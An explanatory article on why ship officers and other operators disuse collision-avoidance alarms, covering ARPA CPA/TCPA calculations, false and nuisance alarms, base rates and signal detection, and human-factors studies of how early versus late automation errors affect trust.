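# Why operators stop using collision-avoidance systems: early false alarms and unexplained advice

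## Collision-avoidance systems, trust and disuse

A collision-avoidance system is equipment or software that detects a risk of collision and warns an operator, advises a manoeuvre or carries one out under supervision. Ships, aircraft and air traffic control centres all have them. The systems make mistakes, and operators sometimes stop using them. They may silence the alarm, check everything by hand, reject the advice or switch the system off. Human factors specialists, who study how people work with machines, call this disuse. They often blame false alarms for it, and unexplained advice is another suspected cause.

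In a hypothetical example, the officer of the watch (the officer in charge of navigation at that hour) is taking a small cargo ship through a busy strait at night, using a radar that is new to her. She has set an alarm to sound for any vessel that will pass within one nautical mile in the next twelve minutes. It sounds for a ferry that turns at a buoy, as it does every night, and passes well clear. It sounds again for an echo that proves to be a rain shower, and then for a tanker that passes at nine-tenths of a mile, as she expected. She switches the sound off. A quarter of an hour later, a symbol on the screen marks a fourth vessel, but she misses it because she is looking at the chart.

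Whether she has made a mistake depends on what the radar can do, what its warnings meant and how she would have managed without them.

### The equipment and the rules

The radar in the example is an ARPA, an automatic radar plotting aid. Without one, an officer who wants to know where another ship is heading has to mark its echo by hand at intervals and draw the line. An ARPA does this for many ships at once. IMO's *Performance Standards for Automatic Radar Plotting Aids (ARPAs)* (1995) require it to track at least 20 targets, to show the trend of a target's movement within one minute and to predict its motion within three. (IMO is the International Maritime Organization, the United Nations agency for shipping.)

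An ARPA bases its collision warnings on two of the numbers it calculates. The closest point of approach (CPA) is the smallest distance two vessels will reach if neither changes course or speed, and the time to closest point of approach (TCPA) is how long they will take to reach it. The officer sets a limit for each number, and the ARPA gives a visual and an audible signal when a target falls inside both. IMO also requires a way to turn the sound off, so the officer in the example used the equipment as its designers intended.

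An ARPA extends a target's present motion in a straight line, so it cannot predict the ferry's turn at the buoy. The CPA is also inexact. In IMO's test scenarios, it may be off by 0.5 to 0.7 miles after three minutes of steady tracking and still meet the standard. The officer can also enter a possible turn of her own and see its effect on every tracked target. Mariners call this function the trial manoeuvre.

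With AIS, the automatic identification system, each ship reports its identity, position, course, speed and heading by radio. According to IMO's *AIS transponders*, the rules require a set aboard all ships of 300 gross tonnage and upwards on international voyages, which leaves out many small craft. Under IMO's *Performance Standards for a Universal Shipborne Automatic Identification System (AIS)* (2024), a ship under way sends its position and movement every 2 to 12 seconds, depending on its speed and whether it is turning. Unlike radar, which takes its own measurements of the other ship, AIS depends on what that ship transmits, some of which its crew enters by hand. The electronic chart display, ECDIS, adds the coast and the depths, and so shows where there is room to turn.

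The COLREGs, the international regulations for preventing collisions at sea, determine who should give way, whatever equipment is on board. When two power-driven vessels in sight of one another are crossing, the one with the other on her starboard side keeps clear, and the other holds her course and speed. When they meet head-on, both turn to starboard. The COLREGs also require every vessel to keep a lookout by sight and hearing, and to use all available means to judge whether a risk of collision exists. An alarm is one of those means, but it does not replace the operator's judgement.

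### Systems that warn, advise or manoeuvre

Li, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence*, list four functions that automation can take over from a person: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding and acting. Collision-avoidance systems differ in how far down this list they go, and therefore in what the operator still has to do.

An ARPA only analyses and warns. The officer judges whether the warning is true, whether it matters and what to do about it. Even the trial manoeuvre leaves the decision to the officer, who proposes a turn and has the ARPA calculate the consequences. Disuse of a warning system means muting its alarm or not looking into its warnings, as in the scene above.

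An advisory system also recommends a manoeuvre, such as an immediate turn of 20 degrees to starboard. The officer must then judge whether that turn is appropriate under the COLREGs and with shallow water on one side. She may agree about the danger and still reject the turn. Officers can therefore stop using an advisory system that has never given a false alarm, if they cannot see why it prefers one manoeuvre to another.

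Some systems also carry out the manoeuvre, while a supervisor, aboard or ashore, monitors the ship and can take over. The IMO has been developing an international code for such ships. The supervisor has to decide whether to intervene and by when. For these systems, disuse means never switching the system on, or taking control from it when it is handling the encounter well.

### What an alarm can get wrong

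A false alarm warns of a danger that is not there, and a miss is a danger for which the system gives no alarm. In the example, the rain shower set off a false alarm. The tanker set off a nuisance alarm, which is correct by the system's settings but of no use to the operator. The tanker did pass inside the one-mile limit, so the radar did what the officer had set it to do, but she could already see the ship.

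The ferry alarm is harder to classify because the ferry's predicted track crossed the limits, but there was never any prospect of a collision. An engineer could log the alarm as correct and the officer could log it as false, and neither would be wrong. IMO's *Adoption of the revised performance standards for radar equipment*, which covers radars installed since July 2008, doesn't resolve this. It defines a "dangerous target" as one whose predicted CPA and TCPA breach the values the operator has preset, so changing a setting can change whether the same target counts as dangerous.

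This matters for the number that best captures an operator's experience of an alarm. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, define the positive predictive value as the share of alarms that are true:

positive predictive value = hits / (hits + false alarms)

An alarm system's positive predictive value is the share of its alarms that are hits, meaning alarms for real critical events. Manzey and colleagues assume that operators form a fair picture of this value from experience but cannot see the technical detection rates. Suppose a radar gives ten warnings in a week, all for vessels inside the preset limits, and only one calls for a turn. The positive predictive value is 1.0 if every vessel inside the limits counts as a critical event, but 0.1 if only those that require a turn count. The value also depends on the base rate,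 which is how often real danger occurs among the situations the system judges, so a technically good detector can still have a low positive predictive value when danger is rare.

Meyer (2004), in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, distinguished compliance, which is acting when the system gives an alarm, from reliance, which is taking the system's silence to mean that all is well. (Other writers use "reliance" for any dependence on automation.) Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, explain that false alarms should wear down compliance and misses should wear down reliance. Designers usually consider misses the more serious error and set the alarm threshold low to avoid them, which protects reliance but reduces compliance. In some of the experiments that Manzey and colleagues review,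 however, false alarms lowered both.

The officer on the bridge shows how an operator can stop complying with alarms and still rely on their absence. She has turned the sound off, so silence no longer carries any information, but she may still read the chart as though silence meant that the system had detected no danger.

### Use, misuse, disuse and abuse

Parasuraman and Riley (1997) defined the standard terms for what people do with automation. Use means that an operator voluntarily switches the automation on or off. Misuse means relying on it too much, which leads people to monitor badly or accept wrong output. Disuse means neglecting or under-using it. Abuse means that designers or managers automate a function without due regard for the effect on human performance, leaving the operator to do whatever the machine does not.

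*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) uses the grounding of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* as an example of misuse. The ship's navigation system malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for a day or more before running aground. The paper's example of disuse is a paper mill where some operators rejected the automatic controllers and lost much of their benefit.

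Parasuraman and Riley name false alarms as a common cause of disuse, and they attribute the false alarms to designers who often set the threshold without considering the base rate. They add that abuse can promote disuse. On this view, other people made most of the choices that lead an officer to mute an alarm, and only telling her to pay attention does not change those choices.

### Trust, and what it should match

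Lee and See treat trust as an attitude. It is a person's expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help achieve her goals when the outcome is uncertain and she is vulnerable. In a sequence they take from social psychology, beliefs about the automation shape this attitude, the attitude shapes an intention to use the automation or not, and the person acts on that intention if circumstances allow.

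Calibrated trust matches what the system can do. Misuse becomes likely when trust exceeds the system's capability, and disuse becomes likely when trust falls short of it. Lee and See call this shortfall distrust, and it is also called under-trust. Questioning an officer is not enough to diagnose under-trust, because calibration also depends on the system's capability, and an officer who has little trust in a bad alarm is well calibrated.

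Lee and See add two refinements, resolution and specificity. Resolution is how precisely trust follows differences in capability. When resolution is poor, a large improvement in the system hardly changes the operator's trust. Specificity is how far trust attaches to particular functions and moments. An officer whose trust is highly specific would trust an ARPA's tracking of a large ship in clear weather but doubt its tracking of a small boat in heavy rain, which roughly matches the ARPA's abilities. An officer whose trust is less specific would doubt the whole set after it performed poorly in a rain shower.

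Lee and See also distinguish three kinds of information on which trust can rest: performance (what the automation does and how reliably), process (how it works and whether its methods suit the situation), and purpose (why its designers built it). False alarms are evidence about performance, while advice without reasons gives the operator little evidence about process. People fill such gaps by inference. An officer who hears an alarm for a rain shower may conclude that the tracker cannot tell rain from ships, and then doubt alarms that have nothing to do with rain. Lee and See argue that trust based on only one kind of information can be quite fragile. A newcomer to an opaque system has only its performance to go on, and has seen very little of it.

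### Why disuse is not the same as low trust

Trust is an attitude and disuse is a behaviour, so an operator's trust in a system doesn't always predict whether they will use it. Drnec, Marathe and colleagues (2016), in *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience*, describe disuse as a continuum, from using the automation too little to abandoning it for manual control. They cite people who reported high trust in an automatic system but chose to work by hand, and others who reported low trust but relied on the system anyway, particularly under heavy workload. Operators' confidence in their own skill and the risk they perceive also affect use. Lee and See add that operators may lack the time to engage the automation, or may find that setting it up takes more effort than it saves.

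*Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm* (Chancey and Handley, 2017) proposes that errors affect behaviour through trust only if the operator has a clear choice and depending on the system carries some risk. If a procedure requires the operator to answer every alarm, the operator can lose trust in the system without any visible change in behaviour. Trust questionnaires and records of what people did therefore cannot substitute for each other.

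Ignoring a system is not always an error, because some automation doesn't help. Strictly, disuse means rejecting automation that would have helped. Wickens and Colcombe cite earlier work in which a person with an alarm outperformed a person alone only when the false-alarm rate was fairly low. They also report that once reliability drops below roughly 75%, people may keep depending on an aid that they would do better to ignore. Manzey and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds that an operator who weighed drawbacks and benefits exactly, and had no way to check the alarms, would ignore every one if the positive predictive value were low enough.

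A ship's officer can usually check a warning by eye. Looking out of the window takes seconds and a collision may sink the ship, so even an alarm that is right one time in ten is worth a look, even if it does not justify a change of course. Since the COLREGs already require a lookout, this kind of checking is ordinary seamanship. It becomes disuse when it repeats work that the system does reliably and delays urgent action.

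The officer's muting of the alarm was probably disuse by this test, because the sound would have made her look up from the chart. Her opinion of the alarm is a separate question. It had been useless all three times, but she could not infer much about the fourth from so few cases.

### From the alarm to the accident

*Cry wolf* is the usual name for people responding to true alarms more slowly, or less often, because earlier ones were false. *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms* (2024), a paper on air traffic control, describes how frequent false conflict alerts that sound the same as other alarms might lead controllers to disregard alerts, which is disuse. With unexplained advice included, this sequence has four steps.

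1. Early in its use, the system gives false or nuisance alarms, or advice whose reasons the operator cannot see.
2. The operator concludes that the system is unreliable, or that it ignores something important about the situation.
3. Her trust falls below what the system's performance warrants.
4. She responds late, checks everything by hand, rejects the advice or switches the system off, and so handles a real danger worse than she would have with its help.

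The sequence can break at any step. The operator's conclusion may be accurate, in which case her low trust is well calibrated. Training and procedure may keep her behaviour steady even as her trust falls. A weaker response to alarms may also do no harm. When Wickens and Colcombe made a cockpit traffic alert more prone to false alarms and less prone to misses, student pilots complied with it less, yet they judged conflicts more accurately and did better at their concurrent flying task.

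## Why so many collision warnings are false

Most of a radar's collision warnings can be false even when it works properly and meets every standard, partly because of how it predicts collisions and partly because real danger is rare.

### How a CPA alarm works

An ARPA measures a target's range and bearing at each sweep of the antenna. From the changes between sweeps it calculates the target's velocity relative to own ship, meaning the ship that carries the radar. Let x and y be the target's distance east and north of own ship, in nautical miles, and let u and v be its relative speed eastwards and northwards, in knots. If neither ship changes course or speed, the squared distance between them after t hours is (x + ut)² + (y + vt)². Setting the rate of change of this expression to zero gives the time at which the distance is smallest:

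TCPA = −(xu + yv) / (u² + v²)

The distance at that time is the CPA:

CPA = √[(x + u × TCPA)² + (y + v × TCPA)²]

A negative TCPA means that the ships have already passed their closest point.

Suppose own ship steers north at 12 knots, and a target 4 miles east and 4 miles north of it steers west at 12 knots. Both x and y are 4. The target's westward motion makes u equal to −12, and own ship's northward motion makes v equal to −12.

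TCPA = −(4 × −12 + 4 × −12) / (144 + 144) = 96 / 288 = 1/3 hour, or 20 minutes

In 20 minutes each ship covers 4 miles, which brings both to the same point, so the CPA is zero.

The radar then compares the two numbers with the officer's limits. The officer in the strait had chosen one mile and twelve minutes. The CPA here is already inside her limit but the TCPA is not, so the alarm doesn't sound for another eight minutes, when the target is 3.4 miles away.

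If the target's course differs by 5 degrees in either direction, the same formulas give a CPA of about 0.25 miles, or 460 metres, and the TCPA changes by only about a minute. An officer could hardly see a 5-degree difference by eye, but it separates a collision from a clear pass, and the alarm sounds for both.

Researchers who design software for autonomous ships still use this test. *Spatial-temporal recurrent reinforcement learning for autonomous ships* (2022) also assumes constant course and speed when it defines the CPA. In *COLREGs Compliant Collision Avoidance and Grounding Prevention for Autonomous Marine Navigation* (2026), the planning software considers another vessel only when its predicted TCPA and CPA both fall below preset limits. Even *Multi-vessel Interaction-Aware Trajectory Prediction and Collision Risk Assessment* (2025), which predicts the tracks of neighbouring vessels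 together, flags a risk when the CPA falls below a fixed threshold.

### Why harbour traffic sets it off

Ships in harbours and straits turn often, but the formulas don't account for turns. Suppose the target in the example is a ferry that always turns south at a buoy it will reach in ten minutes. After eight minutes, the alarm sounds because the predicted CPA is zero. Two minutes later, the ferry turns and passes two miles from own ship. The same thing happens when own ship is about to turn.

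The alarm may also continue for a while after the ferry has turned. According to the IMO, tracking accuracy may drop significantly when either ship manoeuvres or just after the radar begins to track a target.

Measurement error adds more false alarms. *Verification of the accuracy requirements for relative course* (Juszkiewicz, 2016) compares the older IMO standard with the one for radars installed since 2008. The newer standard cut the permitted error in CPA after three minutes of steady tracking from 0.5–0.7 miles to 0.3 miles, but it still permits an error of 1 mile after one minute. These are 95% figures, so one reading in twenty may be worse. The permitted error in a target's true course after three minutes is 5 degrees, the same as the difference in the worked example.

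Juszkiewicz also simulated 36 variants of a collision encounter and found that the standard's tolerances conflict at long range. The standard permits an error of 3 degrees in the target's relative course, meaning its direction of movement as seen from own ship. At 12 miles, that produces a CPA error of more than 0.6 miles, twice what the standard permits. The two tolerances are consistent only when the target is within about 5.7 miles. Early warnings therefore come when the CPA is least certain.

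With a limit of half a mile, an error of 0.3 miles in the predicted passing distance can set off the alarm for a ship that will pass at 0.7 miles, or keep it silent for one that will pass at 0.3. To catch every ship that will pass within half a mile, an officer has to set the limit at about 0.8 miles, which causes more alarms for ships that will pass safely.

AIS avoids the noise of radar echoes, but it can transmit inaccurate or invalid data, as *The Branching-Course MPC Algorithm for Maritime Collision Avoidance* (2019) points out. Accurate AIS data can also cause useless alarms, because the CPA formula doesn't account for land between vessels. *Development of a Concept for Bridge Alert Management* (Motz, Hockel and colleagues, 2009) reports that on two of the six ships where alarms were recorded, the collision alarms included vessels lying in harbour basins on the far side of land.

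The limits themselves account for many of the remaining alarms. Baldauf, Benedict and colleagues (2009), in *Investigations into Enhanced Alert Management for Collision Avoidance*, give the usual settings as 0.5 to 1.0 miles and 12 to 15 minutes. They also suggest safe passing distances, based on what experienced navigators do in the open sea in good visibility: 2.5 times the length of the larger ship for overtaking or for meeting port side to port side, and 5 times its length for crossing. They count any length under one cable (185 metres) as one cable, so for two ships 150 metres long the distances are about 0.25 and 0.5 miles. Ships overtaking or meeting at the suggested distance would therefore set off the alarm at any of the usual settings, and ships crossing would set it off at any setting above 0.5 miles.

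In a channel 0.3 miles wide, ships that meet pass within 0.3 miles of each other, so even a perfect radar with a half-mile alarm limit would sound at every meeting. The officer could reduce the limit on entering harbour, but Motz and colleagues found that crews on three of the six ships they studied never changed any alarm limit, and the others rarely did. Alarms of all kinds were about four times as frequent in confined waters as in the open sea.

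*A perfect warning to avoid collisions at sea?* (Baldauf, Mehdi and colleagues, 2017) describes an earlier analysis that applied fixed limits of 900 metres and 8 minutes to a day of dense traffic recorded by a shore station. At times, 14 collision warnings were active at once.

Other bridge alarms have the same weakness. In *An alarming situation*, Rodyhin (2026) recalls a port approach in which depth and off-track alarms sounded so often that the officer of the watch pressed the stop button almost continuously. The crew expected the shallow water and had left the planned track on purpose.

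Most of these are nuisance alarms under the definitions used so far. In research on cars, Lees and Lee make a similar distinction in *The influence of distraction and driving context on driver response*. They separate false alarms, which the driver cannot connect with any threat, from unnecessary alarms, which occur when the algorithm classes a situation as hazardous and the driver does not. A better sensor would prevent many false alarms, such as the one for the rain shower, but not the unnecessary alarms raised when two ships pass in a narrow channel.

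### Sensitivity and threshold

Signal detection theory is the standard way to analyse a detector that must distinguish two kinds of event using imperfect evidence. A collision alarm's evidence is how close another ship is predicted to come and how soon. Dangerous encounters usually give stronger evidence than safe ones, but the two overlap. For example, a ferry that will turn at a buoy produces the same numbers before the turn as a ship that will hold its course.

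The theory describes such a detector by two quantities. Sensitivity is how well the evidence separates dangerous encounters from safe ones. The threshold, or criterion, is how strong the evidence must be before the alarm sounds. A *larger* CPA limit means a *lower* threshold, because the alarm then sounds on weaker evidence.

Two rates show where a detector stands. The hit rate is the share of dangerous encounters that set off the alarm, and the false-alarm rate is the share of safe encounters that do. Wiczorek and Meyer (2019), in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, calculate sensitivity, written d′, from the two:

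d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the normal (bell-shaped) curve, in standard deviations from the middle. A detector that catches 99% of dangers and sounds for 5% of safe encounters has a d′ of 2.33 + 1.64, or about 4. If the designer lowers the threshold, both rates rise and d′ stays the same. Reducing misses this way increases false alarms, unless the designer also raises the sensitivity, for example with more accurate tracking or knowledge of the ferry's route.

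The same trade-off occurs earlier, in the radar itself. The gain control sets how strong an echo must be to appear on the screen. Turning up the gain makes small boats show more clearly, but also rain and waves.

Designers set low alarm thresholds because a miss can lead to the loss of a ship, while a false alarm seems to waste only a few seconds. Wiczorek and Meyer call this the fail-safe approach and blame it for the large number of false alarms in almost all safety-related work. Suppose a miss does a thousand times as much harm as a false alarm. Sounding the alarm then reduces the expected harm whenever the probability of danger is above about one in a thousand, even though nearly all alarms near that threshold will be false.

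Operators' need for time to react is another reason to set a low threshold. Jones, in *Approaches to Enhance Driver Situational Assessment Aids*, a thesis on car collision warnings, explains that an earlier alert gives the driver a better chance of avoiding the hazard but is more likely to be unnecessary, because the sensor may be wrong or the situation may change before the hazard arrives. On a ship, a longer TCPA limit gives the officer more time to turn, but it also leaves more time for the ferry to turn first and make the alarm unnecessary.

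The weak point in this reasoning is its assumption that every false alarm does the same harm, a few lost seconds. If each one also makes the officer a little slower to answer the next alarm, the harm is greater and the best threshold is higher. How much higher depends on how strongly people react to false alarms, which experiments would have to measure.

### When danger is rare

A low false-alarm rate does not guarantee a high positive predictive value, because the first is a share of safe encounters and the second a share of alarms. Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a cause once its effect has appeared, connects the two. Let p be the base rate of danger, h the hit rate and f the false-alarm rate. A true alarm requires a dangerous encounter that the system detects, which has probability hp. A false one requires a safe encounter that sets off the alarm, which has probability f(1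 − p). The positive predictive value is the first as a share of both:

positive predictive value = hp / [hp + f(1 − p)]

A detector with a 99% hit rate and a 5% false-alarm rate gives mostly false alarms if only one encounter in 1,000 is dangerous. Of 100,000 encounters, 100 are dangerous, and the alarm sounds for 99 of them. It also sounds for 5% of the 99,900 safe encounters, which is 4,995 times. So 99 of the 5,094 alarms are true, or about 2%.

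Better detection would hardly raise the share of alarms that are true. Even if the system caught every danger, that share would still be about 2%, because nearly all the alarms come from safe encounters. To make half the alarms true, the designer would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 0.1%.

Raising the threshold can do that, but the system will then miss more dangerous encounters. The table varies only the threshold, with sensitivity and base rate fixed. It assumes that the evidence from safe encounters and the evidence from dangerous ones follow normal curves of equal width.

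| Dangers detected | False-alarm rate | Misses per 100,000 encounters | False alarms per 100,000 encounters | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 19% | fewer than 1 | about 18,900 | 0.5% |
| 99% | 5% | 1 | about 5,000 | 2% |
| 95% | 1% | 5 | about 1,000 | 9% |
| 80% | 0.09% | 20 | about 90 | 48% |
| 50% | 0.004% | 50 | about 4 | 93% |

Even with this very sensitive detector, an alarm that is correct about half the time would miss one danger in five, which few designers would accept.

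Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997) reached the same conclusion about cars in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*. They wrote that engineers had already built systems with high detection rates and low false-alarm rates, but because collisions are so rare, only a small proportion of alarms would be true. Like the calculation above, their argument deduces this from a low base rate and does not establish how low the rate is on a given road or sea route.

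The share of alarms that are true depends heavily on the share of encounters that are dangerous. If one encounter in 50 were dangerous, 29% of the same detector's alarms would be true. The share of dangerous encounters depends on what counts as an encounter, and counting every distant ship on the screen lowers it.

The base rate also affects how to interpret experiments. In the study by Wiczorek and Meyer, participants sorted faulty products from sound ones, and half of the products were faulty. When the better of the two decision aids advised rejecting a product, it was right nine times in ten. If only one product in 1,000 had been faulty, fewer than 1% of its warnings would have been true at the same sensitivity and threshold. Participants in such an experiment therefore use an alarm whose warnings are true far more often than the same detector's would be at sea.

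An alarm that is true 2% of the time is still informative. In the example, the chance of danger is one in 1,000 before the alarm sounds and about one in 50 afterwards, roughly twenty times higher.

### The first weeks after installation

One reason to expect more false alarms when a system is new is that the crew may not have adjusted it yet. In a radar manual on ManualsOnline, the manufacturer Furuno tells users to set the CPA and TCPA limits to suit the ship's size, speed and turning performance, and to adjust the gain and the controls that suppress echoes from rain and waves. Until someone does this, the alarm uses settings that weren't chosen for that ship. Default AIS settings can cause more false alarms. On the ships that Motz and colleagues studied, the collision calculation applied by default even to "sleeping" AIS targets, which the officer had not selected for attention.

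Faulty connections to other instruments may also cause false warnings. An ARPA needs the ship's own heading and speed. Wrong values for either can cause serious errors in its output, according to a British government guidance note, *MGN 379 MF Amendment 1 use of electronic navigational aids*. An installer may introduce such a fault, and the crew may take some time to find it.

An officer new to an area gets the same number of alarms as one who knows it, but has to investigate more of them and finds more of them baffling. An officer who knows a ferry's route sees at once why it has set off the alarm and can dismiss it. To a newcomer, the same alarm looks at first like a real threat and then like a radar error.

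It is unknown whether false alarms are more common soon after a system is installed. Motz and colleagues watched each ship for between 11 and 27 hours and sorted the alarms by sea area, equipment and type, but did not compare new installations with old ones. Their results give some reason to doubt that the rate falls much with time, since it would fall only if crews tuned their settings, and these crews seldom changed the alarm limits. The Furuno manual warns that CPA errors are greatest during "the initial tracking period", meaning the first minutes after the radar picks up a target, so this period recurs with every new target on old sets as well as new ones.

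Even if the rate of false alarms never changed, early experience would be discouraging, because most newcomers would form their first opinion of the system from false alarms alone. If 2% of alarms are true, the chance that the first ten are all false is 0.98^10, or about 82%. An officer would have to hear about 35 alarms to have an even chance of hearing a true one.

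## How early errors affect trust

A crew with a new collision alarm will usually hear several false alarms before a true one. False alarms would lower trust at any time, but early ones may lower it more because the crew has no good experience to weigh against them. But an officer who has heard a hundred correct warnings may lose more trust after the first wrong one, because she had stopped expecting errors.

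### The first failure

Wickens and Xu (2002) proposed that trust in an automated system can drop further at its first failure than at later ones. Sanchez (2006) explains their reasoning in *Factors That Affect Trust and Reliance On An Automated Aid*. Each success raises the operator's expectations, so the first failure after a long faultless run comes as a surprise. The size of the surprise depends largely on what the instructions led the operator to expect. *Learning From the Slips of Others* describes a longer-lasting effect, in which the first failure is a strong anchor on the operator's later use of the system.

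A system's first failure can come early or late. By Wickens and Xu's reasoning, a first false alarm should do less harm to trust in the first hour than in the third month, unless the operator expected the system to be perfect from the start.

Many people may expect automation to be flawless. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* describes a "perfect automation" schema, in which people start with this expectation and then underrate the automation once it errs. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) assumes that newcomers think this way. It cites a pilot's view of an automatic ground collision avoidance system, which takes over to keep an aircraft from hitting terrain. The pilot thought that one mistake would probably make pilots turn the system off, but this is one person's prediction, not a record of what pilots did.

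Sanchez also describes a 1992 experiment in which Lee and Moray had people run a simulated plant with an automatic pump. A failure after a period of reliable operation lowered trust significantly, but a failure after other failures had little effect. When the pump failed on every trial, trust began to rise again, perhaps because people got used to a faulty machine. Trust recovered quickly once the pump worked properly.

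### Early and late errors compared

Sanchez tested the effects of error timing with a simulated farm vehicle. Sixty people aged 18 to 24 and sixty aged 65 to 75 drove it for an hour with a collision-avoidance system, which turned an indicator red when a deer stood in the way. They pressed one key to steer round the deer and held down another to look outside. While looking outside, they could not use the controls for a second task, which was to keep a drifting square in the middle of a box.

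The system was right in about 95% of the 240 fifteen-second intervals. It made ten errors of one kind, either all false alarms or all misses, followed by one error of the other kind. Some participants encountered the errors in the first half hour, some in the second, and some throughout. The penalty for obeying a false alarm was the same as for hitting a deer. In the false-alarm groups, 50 of the 60 alarms were true, so even these participants had a much better alarm than most ships' officers are likely to have.

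On a questionnaire at the end of the hour, participants who had encountered the errors late trusted the system less than the other two groups did. Those who had encountered them early had just spent half an hour without any, so their trust had had time to recover. The result therefore doesn't rule out special harm from early errors.

Their behaviour changed less. In Sanchez's trend lines for the younger participants, the share who looked outside at each alarm fell from about 68% to 60% over the error-free half hour after the early false alarms. When the early errors had been misses, and nearly every alarm had been true, the share fell from about 73% to 13%. Each group had only ten people. Some of the checking was also ordinary caution, since younger participants whose system made no errors in the first half hour were still checking more than half of its alarms by the end of it.

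Sanchez also looked for a first-failure effect. Participants checked notably more after the first error when it followed 30 faultless minutes, but showed no clear increase when the errors began sooner. Most participants had checked heavily from the first minute, so they had little trust for an early error to reduce. This fits Wickens and Xu's account.

Early errors also made people slower to learn what the system was bad at. When errors were present from the beginning, younger participants with false alarms and those with misses took about half an hour to start treating the alarms differently. When errors began after half an hour of faultless operation, the difference emerged after about 12 minutes of errors.

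*When Algorithms Err* (2023) reports two experiments in which people used a predictive algorithm that made one substantial error. When the error came soon after they started, it reduced their reliance on the algorithm substantially and persistently. An error after extended use reduced reliance less, and only temporarily. When users had more control over how they used the predictions, the timing of the error no longer had a significant effect.

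In *When the AI is wrong*, Mesters expected the same pattern but did not find it. Mesters analysed data from 197 participants who worked in a simulated chemical plant, estimating the percentage of orange pixels in an image, where orange represented a reactive substance in a container. They gave an estimate, saw a simulated AI assistant's recommendation and then gave a final estimate. One recommendation in ten was faulty. Participants who met the error early rated the assistant as *more* trustworthy than those who met it late, but the two groups did not differ significantly in how far they followed its advice. Mesters suggests that most participants may not have noticed the errors, but enough must have noticed them for the ratings to differ.

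Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025), in *How Can I Trust You?*, found no significant difference between early and late failures in how much they reduced trust. Forty people sat in a driving simulator and could watch videos while the car drove itself along 33 kilometres of motorway. Twice during the drive, the car swerved into the next lane for about 20 seconds. For half the drivers this happened in the first ten kilometres, and for the others in the last third of the route. Eight times during the drive, participants rated their trust on a scale from 1 to 7. Trust fell by 31% after an early failure and by 35% after a late one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

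In the early-failure group, where the researchers could follow the recovery, trust returned to its earlier level within the same drive. The drivers also watched the road less closely as soon as the car drove properly. However, they were not quite new to the system, since all of them had already completed two drives of about 15 minutes, one of which included slight swerves. The researchers told them that each drive used a different version of the system, but drivers may well have carried their opinions over from one drive to the next.

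### Why the results disagree

Earlier research on robots had produced conflicting results about whether early or late failures do more harm to trust. In *Effects of changing reliability on trust of robot systems*, people worked through difficult robot-handling scenarios while the robot's reliability changed. According to Ebinger and colleagues, late failures harmed trust more in one earlier experiment, and early failures harmed it more in another. The difference may come from how trust was measured. The first team gave a questionnaire after the interaction, when a late failure was still fresh. The second added up ratings from the whole session, which captures more of the damage from an early failure because more ratings follow it.

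In a hypothetical case, an operator's trust starts at 6 on a seven-point scale, drops to 3 after an error and then recovers by one point at each rating.

| Error | Trust at ratings 1 to 8 | Average | Last rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 6, 3, 4, 5, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 5.25 | 6 |
| Late | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6, 6, 6, 3 | 5.63 | 3 |

Both errors lowered the trust rating by three points, but the early one looks worse in the average rating and the late one looks worse in the last rating. Ebinger and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing the ratings just before and just after each failure.

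Sanchez gave the questionnaire at the end of the hour, so late errors would look worse even if early errors did equal damage. The same bias would explain Mesters's result if participants rated the assistant after the last trial. It could also affect much of the older literature, because most earlier researchers measured trust only once, after the experiment (*Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, 2021).

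The results of *When Algorithms Err* are harder to explain this way, because they measure how much people relied on the predictions, and the early loss of reliance persisted. Kahr, Rooks and colleagues (2024) also study how the timing of errors affects willingness to follow AI advice in *The Trust Recovery Journey*. People's willingness to act on advice may recover at a different speed from the trust they report, as seems to have happened in Sanchez's simulator.

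The severity of the errors might also explain why one experiment produced a large drop in trust and another a small one. A car that swerves into the next lane alarms people more than a poor estimate of orange pixels. But severity does not explain why early and late errors that are equally severe should have different effects within one experiment. Freel, Pias and colleagues (2024) study severity together with timing in *Examining Trust Erosion in Human-AI Collaboration*, and advise developers to put accuracy first where a mistake could be severe.

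Control looks more promising. Mesters's participants had considerable control over the advice because they could settle on any figure between their own estimate and the assistant's, and the timing of the error did not affect how far they followed it. *When Algorithms Err* would predict this result. People with this kind of control can follow the advice a little less after an error instead of having to accept or reject all of it. Indiana University's *Reducing Polarization through Generative AI*, which summarises research on the same question, reports that people who can adjust how much they depend on AI recommendations are also more satisfied and more willing to rely on them.

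An officer has less room for compromise with a collision alarm. She can change its limits, but it gives no partial warnings, and her only choice when it sounds is whether to look up.

### When a poor system gets better

The evidence so far concerns systems that were reliable apart from a few errors. In *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability*, Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues studied one that began badly and improved. At Dalhousie University, 98 people judged whether each of 300 images contained more blue or more orange, when the true ratio was 51 to 49. An automated aid gave its answer before each image appeared for 1.2 seconds. For 53 participants, the aid was right half the time in the first 50 trials, then improved by ten percentage points in each block of 50 until it made no errors. For the other 45, it started with no errors and got worse by ten points per block.

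Trust declined whether the aid was getting worse or better, and it was still falling when every recommendation was correct.

One explanation, from the Dalhousie University laboratory, is that people learned early that the aid was not worth considering and so became less and less likely to check its performance. Nobody told them whether their own answers or the aid's were right, so they could find out that the aid had improved only by assessing it themselves.

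Two other results complicate this account. Participants' accuracy rose along with the aid's, which suggests that they followed its advice at least some of the time, whatever they thought of it. And when the laboratory gave 49 new people an aid that started at 70% accuracy, their trust rose as the aid improved, even though in the first 50 trials they had trusted it less than the earlier group had trusted the coin toss. Low trust at the start therefore did not rule out recovery. It seems to have mattered more whether the aid was useful enough for people to keep paying attention to it.

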